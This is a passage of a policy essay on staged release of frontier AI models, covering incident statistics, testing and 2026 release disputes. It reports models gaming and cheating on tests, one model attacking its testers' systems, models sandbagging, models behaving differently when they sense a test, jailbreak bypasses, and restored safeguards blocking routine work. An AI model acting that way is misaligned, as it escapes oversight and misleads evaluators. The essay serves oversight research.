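| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 53% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 74% |

Permitting an incident or two also gives the developer less reason to hide the first one. The developer should still have to explain each incident and fix its cause, as engine makers do under ETOPS.

### A ladder of four stages

The rule of three also limits how much larger each stage should be than the one before. After a stage of n account-months with no incidents, the highest plausible rate is 3/n. At that rate, a next stage with ten times as many account-months could produce up to 3/n × 10n = 30 incidents, and one with five times as many could produce up to 15. A regulator can decide how many incidents it could accept in a bad case and divide by three to find how many times larger the next stage can safely be.

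Researchers on self-driving cars have developed a more formal version called confidence bootstrapping. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), it ties each step of a deployment to a conservative estimate of how long the vehicles will run without failure, which improves as they accumulate safe operation.

The table below illustrates a ladder of stages for a model that runs on the developer's servers. A "good model" has a true rate of 1 incident per 100,000 account-months. The last column gives the number of incidents expected if the model has the worst rate still plausible after the previous stage and nobody stops the current stage early.

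| Stage | Accounts | Months | Incidents permitted | Rate shown by passing | Expected incidents, good model | Expected incidents, worst plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Below 1 in 330 | 0.01 | Unknown |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 0 | Below 1 in 3,300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 2 | 1 | Below 1 in 10,500 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 2 | 10 | Below 1 in 29,000 | 5 | 47 |

A good model passes all four stages about 80 percent of the time. A bad model, with one incident per 1,000 account-months, has a 37 percent chance of passing the first stage. It is almost certain to fail the second, which would produce about ten incidents if it ran to the end. If the developer had started with 250,000 accounts, the same model would have caused about 250 incidents in the first month.

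The "unknown" in the first row is the ladder's weakest point, because nobody has used the model yet and only tests can justify giving it to the first 1,000 accounts.

The stages take seven months in total, longer than one American company could wait on its own before a rival passed it. The developer would, however, have paying customers from the first month. A regulator could shorten the stages by allowing more accounts in each, but a bad model would then reach more people before anyone knew it was bad.

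The table also counts each stage separately, because developers rarely leave a model unchanged for seven months. The regulator can add the stages together if the model stays the same, but any change makes the earlier record weaker evidence about the current version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, points out that a system can improve on average while individual updates make it less reliable.

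A record of safe use also counts for less when the users change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much safe driving in one setting should count in another. In its example, a car has completed 200 driving scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises a cautious estimate of confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and adding more has almost no effect. Vetted security firms and the general public probably differ at least as much as two kinds of road, so a long clean record with the firms can't replace a new stage with the public.

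### How fast to widen when harm shows up late

So far the ladder assumes that someone notices an incident as soon as it happens. A stolen database may turn up for sale only weeks later, and the number of users may have grown a great deal by then. If a stage starts with N users, the number doubles every D days, and harm takes L days to come to light, the number of users at detection is

N × 2^(L/D).

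With 1,000 users at the start and a 30-day detection lag, doubling the number of users every week gives about 19,500 users at detection, while doubling it every 30 days gives 2,000.

Total use during the lag differs less than these figures do, because most of the extra users arrive near the end. It is about 6,200 account-months with weekly doubling and 1,400 with monthly doubling. Weekly doubling therefore causes about four times as much harm if harm depends on use, and nearly ten times as much if every user who has the model when the problem emerges is affected.

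Real products have grown at very different speeds. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. At that rate, rides grow by only about 15 percent during a 30-day lag. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Even if it had started with a million users on the first day, that number would have had to double about every nine days, growing tenfold in 30.

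The doubling time should therefore be longer than the detection lag. A developer that wants to grow faster can shorten the lag. If the number of users doubles weekly, noticing harm after 15 days instead of 30 cuts the number of users at the time of detection from 19,500 to about 4,400. This gives developers that want to sell quickly a commercial reason to pay for good monitoring.

If harm takes a month to appear, incidents from the last month of a stage will surface only after the next stage has begun. The regulator should hold the number of users steady for an extra month at the end of each stage before deciding whether to begin the next, which would lengthen the ladder from seven months to eleven. The FDA's two months of follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines served the same purpose.

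### Where counting fails

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone able and willing to carry out a major attack with the model's help. The chance that a stage includes such a person is 1 percent with 1,000 accounts, 22 percent with 25,000 and 92 percent with 250,000. Vetting lowers the chance further in the early stages. The first three stages would therefore probably pass without a major attack even if the model would help any attacker who asked.

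The rule of three assumes that each use carries a separate risk, and that assumption fails once somebody publishes a way past a safeguard. Every user can then try it the same day, and the incident rate may jump from almost zero to something large. Months of clean use before publication are therefore very weak evidence of how safe later use will be.

**Catastrophes** are too rare to measure by counting. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a billion account-months, a developer would need 3 billion account-months without one, or 100 million accounts for 30 months. Carmakers have the same difficulty with deaths. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that most companies whose cars come close to the safety target will see no fatal failures in testing, and that telling a safe car from a slightly unsafe one may take more driving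 than is feasible. Even one AI disaster would be too many, so a rule that stops the rollout after the first would act too late.

Counting harms works when they are fairly common, limited in size and visible within weeks. For other harms, a regulator has to look for the cause before the harm happens, mainly by testing what the model can do, trying to break its safeguards, and testing how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching.

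### How reliable the tests are

A **capability test** gives the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a network, with its safeguards off and good tools available. If the model can't do the task, it matters much less how many attackers have accounts or how quickly a way around the safeguards spreads. Success is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but failure is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have used poor tools or given up too early.

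Models can also distort their test results by cheating. UK AISI monitored its capability tests for cheating and treats the rates it found as minimums, since the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which is a safer error for a regulator than underestimating it.

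The more dangerous error occurs when a model hides what it can do. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (January 2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the institute's findings, reported that models could sometimes hide their abilities when testers told them to, but that there was no evidence yet of models doing so on their own initiative.

**Attacks on safeguards** give a clearer answer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, but a determined criminal group can spend longer than that. Such a test can therefore show how much skill and time an attacker needs, but not that a safeguard will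 hold. A rule can set a minimum for that skill and time, and the regulator can separately check how fast the developer closes a bypass after someone reports it.

**Tests of behaviour** check whether a model would deceive its users, sabotage work or break out of its limits, given the chance. They are the least reliable of the three, mainly because models can often tell a test from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one such evaluation. That is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

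Experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that almost never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, it misbehaved more often. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research found that training models against secret misbehaviour reduced it but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

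Making tests more realistic will help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes tasks that nobody gives to models yet, so a sufficiently informed model given one could reasonably suspect that it was being tested, however realistic the details.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to say whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results weren't reliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a worse case, in which Anthropic's automated tests gave no warning of severe misalignment in a version of a model saved during training, although that version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Regulators should therefore treat a bad score on today's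 behaviour tests as a good reason to stop, but give little weight to a good score.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case can combine these tests with the record of use. Its main advantage over a list of test scores is that the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so an evaluator can challenge the weakest step. If the argument relies on the model's good behaviour in tests, the developer should also have to explain why the conclusion would still hold if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

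Work on self-driving cars again suggests looking for firmer support in what engineers can justify before a car is driven. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor replied to Kalra and Paddock that nobody would build a car without many precautions, so safe miles add to existing confidence instead of starting from nothing. But he added that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on that earlier justification. Some of the earlier confidence can come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check them by conventional methods.

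Evaluators can check some things without relying on the model to behave naturally, such as whether an agent can reach outside networks, whether the logs are complete and how quickly staff can shut the model down. These checks reveal less about the model than a working behaviour test would, but they are much harder for the model to fool.

For the ladder above, the evidence could build up like this:

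1. Before the first 1,000 accounts, evaluators run capability tests with the safeguards off and confirm that the developer can cut off one user or the whole model within minutes.
2. Before 5,000, skilled outsiders spend a fixed number of hours trying to find a general bypass. The developer shows how long it takes to close whatever they find.
3. Before 25,000, evaluators plant harmless imitation incidents to see what share the monitoring catches. The regulator then adjusts the incident count for those it missed.
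4. Before 250,000, the developer submits a full safety case. It has to cover the day after a bypass becomes public, and any disaster that the earlier stages were too small to reveal.

If the capability tests show that the model could help with a mass-casualty attack, passing the first three stages shouldn't be enough for the fourth. The regulator should keep the dangerous capability within limited release unless it has evidence that the safeguards hold against experts.

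### Two economic models of the right speed

The calculations above show how much a stage can reveal, but not how much delay is worth. Two economic models of that question give different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about whether people have to use a technology to discover its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using it in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

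A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the probability that the technology is disastrous, times the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. As the probability that the technology is disastrous falls and the technology improves relative to the old one, more sectors should switch. Adoption therefore starts with the sectors that would suffer the least damage, and is slow at first and faster later.

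The most surprising result is that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it makes the long-run benefits so large that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.

In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 percent, almost 60. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years at the 2.6 percent rate, or the first 9 at 3.8 percent.

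Nobody should copy those numbers into a rule, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The waits are long mostly because learning is slow. If a disaster would be expected to take 20 years to occur, a first year without one lowers the probability that it will ever happen only from 20 to about 19 percent. If learning took months, the waits would be much shorter.

The results about companies depend less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler policy lets companies in low-risk sectors choose when to adopt and bars adoption in the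 riskiest sectors until the danger looks small enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation when companies don't bear the full damage. This supports lifting limits on low-risk uses first, as the European Commission did with self-parking cars.

Gans objects to the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and thinks many harms become apparent only in use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

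His own model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the level of adoption as a share of full adoption. Suppose that in each period the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. If society can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth 1 − 4μ now plus 0.9 × (1 − μ) later, which is positive as long as μ is below about 39 percent. Between 25 and 39 percent, the first period brings an expected loss, but what society learns is worth more than that loss.

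Gans finds that if adoption can't be reversed, someone who expects the technology to be beneficial should start more slowly than they otherwise would, to avoid getting stuck with a harmful one. But someone moderately pessimistic, who would otherwise not adopt at all, should adopt a little in order to learn.

Gans is right that waiting teaches little about some harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn. But Gans's model overstates the benefit of speed for common harms because it assumes that learning rises in proportion to use. A harm that happens once in 1,000 account-months is almost certain to appear within 10,000 account-months, or 4 percent of one month's use with 250,000 accounts. It would show up in the second stage of the ladder, and a full release would reveal little more about it. Gans's case for wider use is much stronger for harms that arise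 only when every school or employer uses a model, because small stages won't reveal them.

The case for learning from use is weakest for catastrophes, because the first clear signal may be the catastrophe itself. Evidence about those risks has to come from the laboratory, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to improve the tests. Learning from use is also safer with a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it. Published weights are close to Acemoglu and Lensman's case of a technology that nobody can switch off.

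## Running a phased release: widening, holding and withdrawing

Once a developer and a regulator have agreed on the size and length of each stage, running the release means choosing the first users, monitoring what happens, deciding when to widen access, and withdrawing the model if necessary. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went through nearly every part of the process, including an unplanned withdrawal.

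### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the public model was but not how many people had it.

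The last column of the table shows how credible people found the model's writing, in a survey by researchers at Cornell University.

| Parameters | Published | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave four research institutions the largest GPT-2 model before releasing it to the public. One of them, a centre that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. In August OpenAI thought that a working detector of the model's text would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but in November its own detector reached only about 95 percent. OpenAI still published the largest model, explaining that its text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's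 and that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

The episode showed that a developer could hold a model back and get useful outside research done in the meantime. Two other groups, at Hugging Face and at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases. The episode showed much less about whether waiting prevented harm. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the copies they had downloaded, so the lack of reported misuse was weak evidence. It also couldn't have recalled the model if evidence of harm had emerged. In its August post, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change the plan, but it didn't specify which findings or how much misuse.

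Other developers published models larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI reached the last stage of its release. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give the field a full example. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need to create many such examples. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

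A leak can also end a stage without the developer deciding to end it. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image model, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Claude Mythos Preview: selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that let selected organisations use it to repair their own software before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic chose the users, naming 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and adding more than 40 other organisations that build or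 maintain critical software.

Anthropic cited unusually concrete evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic described these flaws only after the programs' maintainers had fixed them. For flaws that were still open, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

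Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired, so the length of a head start in weeks overstates how much it helps defenders. If a limited release is meant to give defenders time, the condition for ending it should cover repairs as well as discoveries.

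On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had started a similar scheme in May. According to Claw Times, it gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on security work. The standard GPT-5.5 stayed on general sale.

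The stage lasted nine weeks and ended on 9 June, when Anthropic offered the partners Mythos 5 as a replacement and released the same underlying model to the public, with safeguards, as Fable 5. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. Both the statement and the release may be defensible, because Anthropic had called for safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and those on Fable 5 were deliberately crude, sending most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. But Anthropic had not published a pass mark for the safeguards in advance, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week.

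### Fable 5: released, suspended and restored

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone at once, except that it phased in access for subscribers, and only because it was short of computing capacity. A few customers had tried the model early, and the Glasswing partners had used a closely related model for two months. But those partners were trusted defenders, so their experience showed little about how well the new safeguards would withstand hostile members of the public.

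Anthropic relied on tests for that. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal bypass, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short testing period.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government said it was concerned that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico had reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

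Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one case in which Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

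The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the test is good because it measures what an attacker would gain over tools already on sale. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. On this evidence, the bypass was minor. The government's caution is easier to defend for the first weekend, when officials had a report of a successful bypass and little time to compare models, than for the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

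Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but not yet to Anthropic's foreign partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

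Some users complained that the restored model blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would send some routine coding work to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's competitors kept selling their models throughout. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model, or use Anthropic's Opus 4.8. OpenAI was also preparing its next release, which it had been discussing with the government since before the order.

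### GPT-5.6: about 20 companies

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. Its source said the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

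The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the government had approved their participation, and OpenAI had not expected such a tight limit. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders who needed them.

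OpenAI published evidence to support its case. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working one. That put it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety framework. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time to search automatically for universal bypasses.

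The limit also applied to the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. This may be because OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan objected that the government had published no criteria, so a company could neither know which models the government would hold back nor appeal its decisions.

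After about two weeks and more testing by CAISI, OpenAI opened all three versions to the public in July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 days earlier.

The preview could not have shown how often the public would misuse GPT-5.6. Twenty companies had access for two weeks, which is about ten account-months if each company counts as one account. They were also trusted partners that the government had approved, so they were unlikely to attack anyone. OpenAI used the time to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which trusted companies can test well. Otherwise, the preview mostly gave testers two weeks to attack the safeguards before the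 public could.

OpenAI probably lost some business because of the preview. Fable 5 returned five days into it, so for about a week Anthropic could sell its best public model to everyone while OpenAI could not. By August both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Anthropic's hold on new general releases

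At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", Amodei said (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

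Here Anthropic stopped because its safeguards were too weak, before a bypass or an order forced it to, which is how a hold should work. The weakness of this hold is that Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough, and it loses sales until they are.

Anthropic's shares, which had started trading that month, rose by roughly 7 percent after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is poor evidence that investors reward holding models back, because the announcement also covered the training delay and a set of proposed laws, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend.

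### Step 1: choose the first users

The main choice is whether to pick users for the good they can do or for what the developer can learn from them. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners for the good they could do. It estimates that a successful attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Such users are a poor sample of the public, so a developer that wants to know how ordinary customers will behave should add a random sample of them as a separate group, once laboratory tests justify it.

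Early access is also worth money. A bank that repairs its software early makes its customers safer and leaves its competitors no worse off, but a security company can use the model to improve a product that it sells against companies without access. The first Glasswing partners included two such security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for the project's participants. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, got an early look at what a competitor's model could do.

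Giving defenders a head start makes some of this advantage unavoidable. The developer can reduce it by publishing the entry conditions, letting anyone who meets them apply, and admitting direct competitors on the same day. If there are more qualified applicants than places, a lottery is fairer than choosing the largest customers. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

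Someone other than the developer could also choose who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board", partly because outside testers may keep quiet about bad results if the developer can take away their access. A board would reduce that risk, but it would need clear criteria of its own. Otherwise applicants would just have to please the board instead of the developer.

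The selection is going wrong if the first users are mostly the developer's biggest customers and investors, or if they report nothing but successes.

### Step 2: decide what to log

Logs have to let staff reconstruct an incident. For each session, they should show the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the tools the model used and any request that a classifier blocked. The main choice is how much of the users' text to keep, and for how long. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days, including records of traffic that reaches its models through other companies' cloud services. The company logs every time an employee looks at the data, and says the policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers.

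Thirty days is a short time to keep usage records when some harms surface slowly. If a stolen database turns up for sale after 45 days, the record of how the thief used the model will normally have been deleted. Keeping everything for longer would expose more private data to theft and misuse. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary text after a month, keep flagged sessions and a summary of the rest for longer, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports a serious incident.

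The developer should log mistaken blocks as well as misuse. Otherwise each new safeguard will look like an improvement, because nobody has counted the harmless work it stopped.

Hidden safeguards make the evidence harder to interpret. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests for help with AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened the answer. After complaints, the company made these limits visible within days. WinBuzzer (2026) points out that visible notices also show attackers where a classifier is triggered. A developer with a good reason to hide a safeguard from users should still disclose it to the evaluator.

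If outsiders report most of the serious problems found at this step, the developer's monitoring is missing too much, and a stage with few detected problems is weak evidence of safety. An occasional outside report, like Amazon's, is normal and useful.

### Step 3: write down the conditions for widening and stopping

Before a stage starts, the developer and the regulator should agree on which results will lead them to widen access, hold it steady, or withdraw the model. The main choice is how severe a problem must be to justify each response. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring a bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires, and how easily others could find it.

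A rule could attach responses to such a scale, for example like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One user tries to misuse the model and the safeguards work | Suspend the account and check for similar ones |
| A bypass gives no more help than models already on sale | Repair it, and continue the stage |
| A bypass gives new help with one kind of attack | Admit no more users, and block that kind of task until the developer has repaired it |
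| A universal bypass becomes public, or the model attacks outside systems on its own | Withdraw the model and return users to the last approved version |

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding belongs in the second row, but the government treated it as if it belonged in the last. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about the facts, but Anthropic would have known which facts mattered, and running the same test on other models would have settled much of the argument in a day or two.

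The conditions for widening a release should include a date by which someone must decide whether to widen it, so that a hold doesn't drag on. If the evidence is incomplete on that date, the number of users should stay the same. The developer should also publish the conditions, unless that would help attackers.

When this step fails, it is often because people chose the standard after seeing the results. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had become more cautious because of research on how convincing GPT-2's output was. In November it cited the small rise in the credibility score as a reason to publish. Both readings are reasonable, but with no limit set in advance, almost any score could have supported the release.

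### Step 4: rehearse the withdrawal

The main choice is which groups of users and which functions the developer can switch off separately. If the developer can't identify the members of a restricted group, it has to apply the restriction to everyone. In June, Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the foreign nationals the order covered.

Collecting passport details from hundreds of millions of users would be a heavy burden just to prepare for one kind of order. It is much more practical in a limited release, where the developer already vets each organisation. For general release, a regulator should ask the developer beforehand what it can separate, such as business from personal accounts, one country's connections from another's, or coding agents from ordinary chat, and write its emergency powers to match. Location is only a rough guide to nationality,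 and users can disguise their location.

Customers need to practise as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide written after the order, warns that a company may be using a suspended model without realising it. An internal tool or an automated agent may call the model or switch to the newest version automatically, and a foreign employee may reach the model through such a tool. Moving to another model can also require new checks, for instance on how it handles customers' data.

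A useful drill would redirect a small share of traffic to the older model for an hour, after warning the affected customers. The developer would time the switch and see which customers' systems broke. It should watch agents in the middle of long tasks most closely, since stopping one halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish. Anthropic had an advantage in June because Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

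If the drill shows that the only working control is a switch that turns everything off, staff and officials will hesitate to use it, and small problems will either go unaddressed or lead to a worldwide shutdown.

### Step 5: decide how a withdrawn model returns

Where a reported fault lies should determine whether the regulator accepts a repair or requires a wider review. If one safeguard failed, a new classifier may be enough. If the model itself behaved dangerously, for example by breaking into systems that nobody asked it to touch, a filter on users' requests does not remove the cause. The developer will probably have to train the model further, and the new version should start again at the first stage.

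A repaired safeguard should be tested against more than the reported technique. Anthropic's new classifier stopped Amazon's method almost every time, but an attacker can rephrase a request. Evaluators should try variations that the developer hasn't seen, and run harmless tasks to measure how much ordinary work the repair blocks.

The repaired model can then return in steps. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on a single day, although its safeguards had changed and the false alarms were predictable. Restoring it to 5 percent of accounts for two or three days first would have let Anthropic measure those false alarms and adjust the classifier, with little added disruption after 19 days offline. Hospitals and security teams that lost access in a withdrawal could get it back first.

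A suspension order should also specify the conditions for ending it. The June order took effect immediately, when the government had given Anthropic its evidence only verbally. Rules could require a regulator to give the developer its evidence in writing within two days and to decide within two weeks whether to extend the suspension, explaining why if it does. Without such a deadline, a developer may agree to almost any safeguard to get its product back, including one that does more to satisfy officials than to stop attackers. One sign of such a safeguard is that the restored model refuses so much ordinary work that its users move to a competitor with weaker protection.

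## Deciding who can refuse or withdraw permission

Between June and November 2026, the Commerce Department, the White House and Anthropic each held back frontier models in the US. The government had published no test for either of its decisions, and Anthropic was judging itself. A rule for staged approval has to specify in advance who can refuse a release or withdraw a model.

There are four main candidates. They differ in what they know, how fast they can act and whether anyone can challenge them.

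| Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under its own policy | Its own tests and logs | Within hours | None for outsiders |
| The developer, after a voluntary government preview | Its own tests, plus the government's classified ones | After up to 30 days | None |
| A court, after a licensed private evaluator reports a danger | The evaluator's monitoring | As fast as the court | Ordinary appeal |
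| An agency with power to block, checked by a court | Government examinations, outside evaluations, incident reports | At once in an emergency | Fast court review |

No US law has created either of the last two, so those rows describe bills and proposals from 2026.

### The developer's own policy

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and can switch it off within minutes, but it can also rewrite its policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for binding AI rules, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years.

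Developers need to revise their policies because tests go out of date within months. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has updated a commitment or abandoned it, since the company holds most of the evidence. ARI proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for every developer's policy and revise them regularly. Developers could change their methods as long as the changes didn't reduce the public's safety margin.

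### The June 2026 order and its private rulebook

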